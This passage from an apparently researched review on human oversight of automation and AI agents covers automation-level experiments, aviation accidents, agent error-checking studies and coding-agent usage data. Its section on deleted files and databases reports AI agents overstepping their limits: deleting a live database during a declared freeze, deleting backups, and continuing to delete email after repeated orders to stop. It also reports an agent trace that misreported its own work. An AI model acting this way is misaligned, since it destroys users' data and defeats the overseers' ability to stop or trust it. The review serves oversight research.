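*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a comparison closer to the step from approval to independent action. Participants flew a simulated aircraft, tracking and monitoring by hand while a computer helped with targeting. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the participant decided whether to release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Participants responded faster on the separate monitoring task when they kept the release decision. This is surprising because full automation left them less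 to do, and it suggests that freeing up people's time doesn't automatically make them more attentive.

### Pooling eighteen experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, the general rule that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote.

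The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the researchers could not simply average the results. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then ranked the results, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They measured how well the two rankings matched with Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

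An experiment with three levels has three pairs of levels to compare. If performance rises with automation in two pairs and falls in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means the result rose at every step, and −1 means it fell at every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
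| Workload reported by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in normal operation was the most consistent result. Workload fell with more automation in six of the twelve experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The two experiments by Endsley and her colleagues found effects in opposite directions, with a tau of −0.84 for the navigation task and +0.60 for the boxes. Tau gives the direction and consistency of an effect but doesn't measure its size, such as whether operators of a highly automated system took two seconds longer to recover or two minutes.

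The drawbacks of automation increased most sharply where it went from analysing information to selecting actions. In medicine, this is the difference between a program that diagnoses a patient and one that also recommends the treatment. Across six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is much less reliable than it looks.

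One explanation is that people remember and understand a choice better if they make it themselves. The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever those people might have to take over. They also rejected the rule that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

Levels 7 and 8 of the ten-level scale are both well past the point where the computer starts selecting actions. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to expect trouble when people have to take over from either level, but it doesn't show which is worse.

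The year after the meta-analysis, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues tested people with more practice (*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, 2015). Sixteen employees of Idaho National Laboratory, four of whom had operated industrial processes before, each spent ten hours on the experiment. They ran a simulated plant that heated water, mixed it with an invented chemical and supplied two customers. Before the main trials, each had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without triggering a safety shutdown.

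The plant had four levels of automation. In the manual condition, the operator controlled everything. In the intermediate condition, the computer proposed a correction when a reading began to drift and applied it if the operator confirmed. In the adaptable condition, the operator chose which sections of the plant to hand to the computer. In the automatic condition, the computer ran the whole plant and the operator stepped in only when something failed.

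These faults were harder to notice than the handovers in the box experiment. In some, a pump gradually lost flow with no explicit indication, although the display highlighted any reading that went out of range. The researchers also paused the simulation and asked operators whether a malfunction, a shutdown or a change in demand had occurred in the past three minutes. These questions came close to testing whether operators knew what the system had been doing.

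More automation improved performance in normal running but reduced awareness and worsened performance during faults. Manual control was less efficient but more stable. Adaptable automation, which let people choose what to delegate, beat the intermediate level in normal running but was no better for awareness or handling faults. Even in this experiment, the participants' only job was to watch the plant, and the readings stayed on the screen whether or not anyone asked for them.

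### Do the results apply to real control rooms?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data apply to complex workplaces, partly because of who took part. Only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation clearly helped routine performance in one of the four, clearly harmed it in another and made no difference in two. Three measured situation awareness and found no effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect either. These results are weak support for the lumberjack effect in skilled work, but they are also weak evidence against it because only one experiment tested a failure.

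Jamieson and Skraaning were answering David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the ten-level experiment. By their account, Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflict, but wanted to keep the levels because they are handy and designers have nothing better. He proposed more detailed levels that might predict performance more accurately. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers had already had 65 years to show that the idea works. They suspect that the concept itself is flawed and that more detail won't fix it.

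They also describe practitioners who gave up on levels. Several airlines began with strict definitions of levels for their pilots and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect said that his technical section had reviewed two of the scales over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. These examples concern whether levels help people organise their work, and more automation could make failures harder to handle even if levels don't help with that.

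Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes mainly from simulators of nuclear control rooms. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalysed four studies. In one, from 1998, process experts had rated six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the ratings from records of which automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had taken over from them manually. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any rating. If experts can't reliably say what level a scenario has, researchers can hardly use the level to predict how people will perform in it.

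In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were not. After process experts examined the 17 cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

In the third study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance during failures. The participants worked alone. The presentation describes them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another, so it is unclear how well they represent a professional crew.

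The dispute came to centre on the fourth study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The expected changes in workload and performance during failures did not appear.

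Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- **The automation never failed.** The fault was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the computer support kept working. Such support might reasonably be expected to help crews deal with a plant fault.
- **The awareness test measured something else.** It asked crews how important different readings were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
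- **The crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.** They reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- **The sample may have been too small.** There were eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, which may not be enough to detect a real difference.
- **There was no measure of routine performance.** Without one, nobody could compare normal running with failure.

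Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of these objections in their 2018 presentation, where they pointed out that similar experiments at the same laboratory had detected the expected effects and that the awareness test had responded to changes of scenario. This is a fair answer to the charge that the methods were too insensitive to find anything, but it does not answer the first objection, which matters most for oversight. The experiment suggests that a professional crew can work with automated procedures and still deal with a broken valve, but it does not show whether the crew would notice if the procedure software itself took a wrong step.

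Therefore, neither side has settled what happens when automation makes a mistake in a complex workplace. A 2024 presentation from the Halden Project, the nuclear research programme based in Norway that is behind many of these studies, lists later simulator experiments on automation failure. These are small-scale studies of single operators, so even good results would leave some doubt about full crews.

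### Making the automation's activity visible

Researchers who want operators to know more about automation often recommend "transparency", but engineers use the word in two opposite senses. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing into" a system that shows its goals, actions and effects from "seeing through" one that works so smoothly that people hardly notice it. They prefer to call the first sense "apparency", a word they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. Until somebody asks about it, a level 8 system is transparent only in the second sense.

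Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested seeing-into transparency in three experiments with licensed nuclear crews. In the first two, new displays showed the activity of small automatic devices throughout the plant, including interlocks that block dangerous actions, controllers that regulate quantities such as temperature, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence. Crews performed better with the displays.

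In the third experiment, automation took over the plant's procedures and dedicated displays represented it as an agent, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that what works for a valve controller will work for automation that acts more like a colleague.

The difference is plausible. A display can show everything an interlock is doing, perhaps with one symbol beside a pump. Automation that runs a procedure takes many steps for reasons that depend on one another, and a reader has to follow the steps to judge them. AI agents are much more like the procedure software than the interlock. But the third experiment changed both the automation and the style of display, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit.

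Military research on agents has also produced mixed results. Its best-known design model, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, sets out what an agent should tell the person working with it. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments that tested this model and found that more information sometimes improved task performance, as the model predicted, but not always. Effects on workload were mostly weak. Some experiments found small gains in situation awareness, and another found none. The results are hard to compare because designers put different information into displays meant to represent the same level of the model.

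Skraaning and colleagues distinguish two purposes of information about automation. Comprehensibility lets operators understand and predict what the system does. Traceability lets a plant's owner and regulators find out afterwards how a failure happened. A log that people see only when they ask for it can be excellent for traceability, because investigators have a reason to look and time to read. It helps with comprehensibility only if operators open it while working.

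### Looking for errors in an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find errors in an AI agent's work when they check it. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its plan, actions and screenshots in a trace. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company with some familiarity with agents.

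In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over from the agent. Errors occurred in one in nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price for six participants and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. In the pizza task, one participant read and believed a trace that recorded three items added to the cart, when the cart contained only two.

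For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of the trace. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. The specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example, that a family buying a museum membership wanted no guest passes. Participants came back to finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

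| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps without showing the mistakes in them. The comparison is only suggestive, because each summary was used with different tasks, some of which may have been easier.

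The second study also gives some evidence of how people use information on request. The full trace was always available next to the summary, but participants turned to it only 14 times in 105 reviews, even though their only task at that moment was to check the agent's work. Eight of those times were with the specification, which some people found confusing because it was separate from the agent's process. Only half of the participants used the written trace at all. Participants may have had little need for it, since the summaries already contained the main evidence.

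The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants. Each participant judged answers using both a copy of the ordinary interface and a new one that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement in the new interface brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Half the answers in each condition were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, and the researchers asked them to spend about five minutes on each answer.

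The new interface raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, a negligible difference with so few participants. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

The new interface did reduce the average time participants took to correctly identify an error, from 271 seconds to 230. It also raised average confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

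Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured these differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation and corrects for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. The time saved on errors had a *g* of −0.65, the rise in mistaken confidence had a *g* of 0.85, and the difference in accuracy had a *g* of 0.18. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have lowered accuracy moderately or raised it a lot. Only the interval for mistaken confidence excluded zero, and its lower bound was just 0.01.

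The extra confidence may have come from the ticks beside each requirement. The researchers prepared the new interface by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. A better layout can help people find what a record contains, but it may also make a false record more persuasive.

The agent used GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the agent's error rate is out of date, but their work may be no easier to check. Half of the answers in the third study were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone who has seen an agent succeed a hundred times in a row.

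### Automatic and on-request reports

None of these experiments varied whether a report arrived automatically or on request while keeping the automation and the content of its reports the same. The closest is *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, which found that people used automation more accurately when it gave them more information about itself. Letting people choose how much information they received did not make them more accurate than giving them a fixed amount.

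This counts against the idea that people do better when they can decide what they need to know, though it doesn't show that the choice did any harm. Choosing how much a display shows is also easier than asking for a report at level 8, because seeing the display reminds people that they have a choice.

The agent study allows a rough estimate of how much automatic reporting could help. Participants who checked an answer carefully caught 13 of 24 errors, or 54%. A user who opened the log for half of an agent's tasks, without knowing which ones went wrong, and checked those just as carefully would catch half that share, or 27%. Automatic reports could at most double this, and only if the user checked every one with the same care.

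Few users could check every report this carefully. Participants took almost four minutes per answer, so checking an agent that finishes 20 tasks an hour would take about 75 minutes for every hour of its work. A person who received all 20 reports would have to skim them or leave some unread, and would probably catch well under 54%. A user who asked about only five tasks, but chose them well, might catch more. Whether level 7 or level 8 works better depends on how well people can guess which tasks need checking.

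To measure this directly, researchers could have the same agent make the same rare mistakes for two groups of people who had other work to do. One group would receive a short message after each task, and the other could read the same message in a log. The researchers would record how many mistakes each group found, how long they took to find them, how much time they spent reading, and how confident they were in the work they had not checked. The experiment would need to last weeks, because an hour in a laboratory is too short for people to stop reading messages or forget that the log exists.

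## Accidents and working systems in which automation stayed silent

People in experiments usually know that something may go wrong. Pilots ten hours into a flight, or office workers who have given a task to an AI agent, have less reason to expect trouble and more distractions. Accident and incident reports describe what such people could see, when they looked, and whether they still had time to act.

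### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, an autopilot was flying a China Airlines Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outer engine on the right wing lost power. Less than four minutes later, the aircraft rolled over and went into a dive that tore large pieces off the tail. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

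The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight data recorder to trace what the autopilot was doing. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right, so the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left. It couldn't use the rudder, the normal remedy for uneven thrust, or turn the wheel further than about 23 degrees.

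| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | At or near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left; the captain switches the autopilot off | 64° right |

For the first two and a half minutes the aircraft flew almost level, and its heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The NTSB found only two signs in the cockpit that control was being lost: the falling airspeed, which greatly worried the captain, and the position of the wheel. The captain wasn't holding the wheel and didn't normally include it in his instrument scan.

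The captain could have checked at any time by looking at the wheel or taking hold of it, so the reporting resembled level 8, as it did on the flight with the fuel leak that Norman described. His training manual recommended trimming the rudder and disengaging the autopilot after an engine failure, and either step would have drawn his attention to the problem. The autopilot reached its limit 67 seconds before he switched it off, so an alert at that moment would have given the crew about a minute to respond. The captain might have missed the alert too, because he didn't notice the instrument that showed the bank, right beside the airspeed indicator, until he disconnected the autopilot.

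When the pilots did look at their attitude indicators, the horizon line had swung to vertical, and they concluded that the instruments had failed. The flight engineer decided that the other three engines had failed as well. The NTSB found that the instruments had most likely worked and that the three engines had kept running. Operators can reject a correct reading if they see it so late that it seems impossible.

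Investigators named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. They considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taiwan, but found no sign that it had impaired him. They also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". That finding is also a criticism of the design, because the autopilot kept the aircraft steady by using up its remaining control, and the crew had less reason to check how much was left while the aircraft looked steady.

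### Strasbourg and Nagoya

An Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. The usual explanation, which Inagaki follows, is that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was in a different mode, which controls vertical speed, and flew the plane down at 3,300 feet a minute.

The two numbers look alike, but an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path at a ground speed of 150 knots loses only about 880 feet a minute. The Airbus would therefore have been descending nearly four times as fast as its crew intended.

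The pilots' main displays contained several clues that the flight path was wrong, and Inagaki argues that a careful reading would have revealed the error. But nothing prompted the pilots to read them carefully. They had ordered a descent and the aircraft was descending, so they thought they already knew what the displays would show. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them. From the crew's side, the case resembles level 8, even though the computer was displaying its state all the time.

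Knowing what the automation is doing may not be enough to prevent an accident. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot unintentionally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to land anyway and pushed the nose down. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and countered it, and he pushed harder. According to Inagaki, he knew that the autopilot was in its climbing mode but didn't follow the right procedure to cancel it. A report from the autopilot would therefore have given him no new information.

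### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Shneiderman noted that the manual didn't describe MCAS, and the Lion Air pilots didn't know it existed. They could feel the nose dropping and see the trim wheels turning beside their seats, but no display named the system responsible. For them, the reporting was worse than at level 8. The closest match is level 10, except that the pilots could still stop MCAS with switches that cut power to the motor it used. They lacked the information they needed to recognize that they should use those switches.

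The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. But the crew, like the machine, failed to report. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next pilots learned that they had been used.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. In the second crash, the Ethiopian pilots used the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheels by hand and bring the nose back up. Secrecy about the system therefore explains much of the first crash, but the second shows that pilots also need enough time and a remedy that works.

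### Files and databases deleted by AI agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of new cases involving AI agents, including several in which an agent destroyed data before its user knew.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database after the company's founder had told it to make no changes. It then reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". This is closer to automatic reporting (level 7) than to level 8, since the agent itself disclosed the deletion, but the founder learned of it only when it was complete. Wang and colleagues point out that a ban typed into a prompt reaches the agent through the same channel as every other instruction. Such a ban doesn't block anything. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would have prevented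 the deletion.

The second case involved Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with the files on a user's computer. A man reportedly asked it to organise his wife's desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. He couldn't see which files the agent was removing. Its reporting was at level 8 if it would have listed them when asked, and at a higher level if not. Either way, he had little reason to ask, because tidying a desktop is supposed to remove files from view.

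Other incidents happened too quickly for any report to help. In 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed it to delete data. At a financial services firm, an attacker disguised a request as routine administration and got an agent to export 45,000 customer records. The system logged the export only after the data had left.

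One user, a director of alignment at Meta, watched her agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, delete her email in bulk. She repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Like the pilot at Nagoya, she knew what the automation was doing but couldn't redirect it in time.

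Unprompted warnings can fail too. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when his car drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time it gave seven visual and six audible warnings, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. He had used the system regularly for months and posted videos praising it. Despite the warnings, he apparently showed the same complacency that researchers study in the laboratory.

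### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues examined what forms these failures take and whether the forms change as agents work more independently. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026, and found 950 candidates. After checking the news reports behind each one, they kept 695 in which something had gone wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. Their definition of an agent included chatbots.

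They then sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They also coded each incident as low autonomy, where a person took part in every step, or high autonomy, where the agent took the lead and the person delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents to test the scheme. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure.

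Five of the 12 kinds bear directly on oversight by asking. An incident could count under more than one.

| Kind of failure | What the person lacked | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | Knowledge that there was an error | 114 | 38 |
| Limited visibility | A view of what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
| No timely intervention | Time to act on a visible problem | 6 | 54 |
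| Intervention or handoff failure | A way to stop the agent that worked | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | A way to undo the result | 22 | 20 |

The largest contrast is in the third row, where a person saw the problem too late to prevent it in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) but in only about 1% of the others. Of the four conditions for oversight on request, asking in time is therefore the one that most often stands out as missing in the published cases of independent agents. Wang and colleagues do not infer how common each failure is in actual use, but they note that the pattern fits their explanation that when an agent takes a series of steps without consulting anyone, the user may regain control only after the important step is over.

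All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. The researchers conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as its model. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The same agent would have returned a list if it hadn't had permission to buy.

This supports the case for examining reporting, permission and reversibility separately. It doesn't help in choosing between levels 7 and 8, because the high-autonomy group includes both agents that had a plan approved beforehand and agents whose users saw only a summary afterwards. The researchers couldn't divide the group further because news reports rarely give enough detail. Neither database has a field for how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether the agent had to stop for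 approval, or whether anyone could reverse the outcome.

### Cases that nobody records

The databases are also biased towards silent systems, because somebody must eventually notice even an "undetected" failure for it to be recorded. A deleted folder that its owner never looks for will not appear in them.

Suppose two agents each make 100 mistakes. One reports every action, and its users notice 80 of the mistakes. The other reports only when asked, and its users notice 40. If one in ten noticed mistakes reaches the news, the first agent will have eight incidents on record and the second four, so the second will look twice as safe because its users know less about what it does.

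Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the same databases held roughly 230 more. None of the 23 required a new category, so the list of failure categories is probably sound, but the counts are less reliable. They add that the record may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and events covered by English-language journalists.

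Cases in which the automation's silence did no harm are even harder to find. The engine that failed on China Airlines Flight 006 had lost power on two other flights in the preceding four days. Both times the crew descended and restarted it, and the flight continued normally. The NTSB cited those flights to show that the crew of Flight 006 had enough time to react. They appear in the accident report only because the third failure ended in a dive. There is no account of the thousands of other flights on which an autopilot silently corrected for something.

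Hindsight distorts the cases that do get written up. An investigator knows that the wheel's position was the reading that mattered, but the captain had dozens of readings in front of him and one obvious emergency. Case reports are good evidence that a particular sequence of events can happen, and they often show what failed. Estimating how often it happens would require records of ordinary operation.

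### Deep Space 1

NASA did keep such records for one system that it designed to report very little. Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, carried an experiment called beacon monitoring. Engineers usually contacted a distant spacecraft daily or several times a week to download telemetry, which is detailed data on its condition. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues note in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations* that most of the time the data showed that everything was normal. These contacts took up engineers' time and the scarce large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network.

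In beacon monitoring, onboard software assessed the spacecraft's condition and chose one of four radio tones to send. *Beacon Monitor Operations*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the experiment, compares each tone to a single note on a musical instrument. Small, cheap antennas could pick up the tones. The definitions below are from *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues.

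| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working, and engineers don't need to download data |
| Interesting | Something non-urgent has happened, such as a device reset; make contact when convenient |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft's condition could worsen or data could be lost; for example, the memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft can't recover alone; make contact immediately |
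| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna isn't pointing at Earth, or a fault has prevented transmission |

If a tone called for contact, engineers would download a summary that the software had prepared. The summary listed events since the last contact, then gave detailed readings from around the time of anything abnormal, and then occasional snapshots of every sensor. On the ten-level scale, the tone was a very short automatic report (level 7), the details were available on request (level 8), and the software used its own rules to decide how urgent a problem was, as at level 9.

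The spacecraft sent its tone at set times, for about 30 minutes, even when nothing was wrong. A "nominal" tone meant that the spacecraft was working well enough to transmit. Because the schedule was fixed, engineers who heard nothing at the expected time knew that something needed explaining. The explanation was sometimes trivial. Bad weather and equipment trouble at the ground station spoiled a couple of the tests, and once the spacecraft began transmitting before it had risen above the station's horizon.

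DeCoste and colleagues compare this with a cheaper proposal for SIRTF, an infrared space telescope. The telescope would have sent a signal only if it needed help, and engineers would have listened for one every two hours. That would have cut the longest wait to learn of a fault from 12 hours to two. But if they heard nothing, engineers couldn't have known whether the telescope was healthy or too badly damaged to send a signal. Users of a level 8 system have the same doubt when they haven't asked it for a report.

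The tones were also frequent enough to reveal a problem while there was still time to fix it. Deep Space 1 had an ion engine, which pushes so gently that it has to run for most of the journey. If it stopped for more than a few weeks, the probe would miss its target asteroid. Once routine contacts became weekly, a shutdown could have gone unnoticed for up to a week. A tone between contacts could cut that to a few days, leaving plenty of time to restart the engine. Such a tone would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was lost in nine seconds.

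In the ground system that Sherwood and colleagues describe, routine events triggered an email and significant ones triggered a page, and staff had to acknowledge every notification. A fully automatic version would have contacted the team members on a list one by one until someone answered. Engineers could change which events counted as urgent. For example, an unexplained reset might need an immediate response early in a mission but only a note later, once people understood it.

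The team took months to get the alarm limits right. When they first switched on the software that looked for abnormal readings, several readings went out of range within hours because the limits were in the wrong units. Later, sensor readings drifted past their limits as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun and cooled. Turning the spacecraft to take navigation pictures set off more false alarms. The team then gave the software different limits for different activities, and asked the engineers who knew each part of the spacecraft to set them. A system meant to send few reports depends on this kind of work, because people would learn to ignore it after too many false alarms.

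DeCoste and colleagues estimated that, for the extended mission, beacon monitoring would cut antenna time by 30 hours every four weeks and reduce its cost from $29,198 to $10,950, before counting the engineers' time.

The team declared the technology fully validated in July 1999, and the probe sent tones almost every week from June 1999 to May 2000, but the team didn't rely on it to run the main mission. In all three tests in which the onboard software chose the tone, the ground station detected the "interesting" tone. The spacecraft also carried software to send the urgent tone if a serious fault made the spacecraft shut down non-essential activity, but the team never enabled it. The experiment therefore showed that the signals could get through and that engineers found them useful enough to want more, but not that the beacon would have caught a real emergency.

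The principle would have helped on the China Airlines flight. A signal that changed when the wheel passed 20 degrees would have alerted the crew about 100 seconds before the captain switched the autopilot off, and the computer already had the wheel angle, the only measurement required. The principle would not have helped at Strasbourg, where the computer was holding the descent rate it had been given and all its measurements were normal.

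## How people oversee AI agents in practice

Most evidence about how people oversee AI agents day to day comes from programmers, who were the first to use them on a large scale. A programmer types a request, and a coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. The programmer can usually choose whether the agent asks for approval before each action (level 5) or acts without asking (level 7 or above).

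### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide what an agent may do. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 people in five countries, including 13 who worked for large companies. They used the answers to write a questionnaire, which they circulated through professional contacts, Reddit and social media. Of the 115 eligible people who completed it, 107 went on to the questions about permission and oversight. Respondents could choose several answers.

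| How they oversee an agent | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect it as it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result when it has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review its changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

The percentages for the first and fourth answers add up to more than 100%, so at least ten people chose both. They presumably watch an agent on some tasks and leave it alone on others. About 70% of respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky.

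Some people also check agents less as they grow more confident in them. Of the respondents, 31.8% said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably several times, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about its permission requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

People who watch a reliable agent less aren't necessarily complacent. A deadline is harder to justify as a reason for watching less, because it has nothing to do with how often the agent fails. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some code said they would test whether it worked and ship it without reading any of it.

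The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and some of its results suggest these accounts are too favourable. Although 73% of respondents said they fully understood what their agent was doing, almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues also think more people probably grow careless than admit it. A questionnaire also can't show how often someone does something, since a person who interrupts an agent once a month would tick the same box as one who does so every hour.

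### What the usage records show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to log their work with coding agents on public projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's work in response. They pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Users were thus about ten times as likely to object after the agent had stopped as to interrupt it.

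In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user saved to the project. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Users in these sessions kept 65% of what the agent wrote, compared with 56% in sessions where both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the agent's work was better or people examined it less. An automated scan found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in code that agents wrote almost alone as in jointly written code, which is evidence against the agent's work being better.

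Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers many sessions but only one company's products. About 20% of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, ran with full automatic approval among users with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

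That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others. Users who have switched off approval can't stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it, and some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. In a large sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it.

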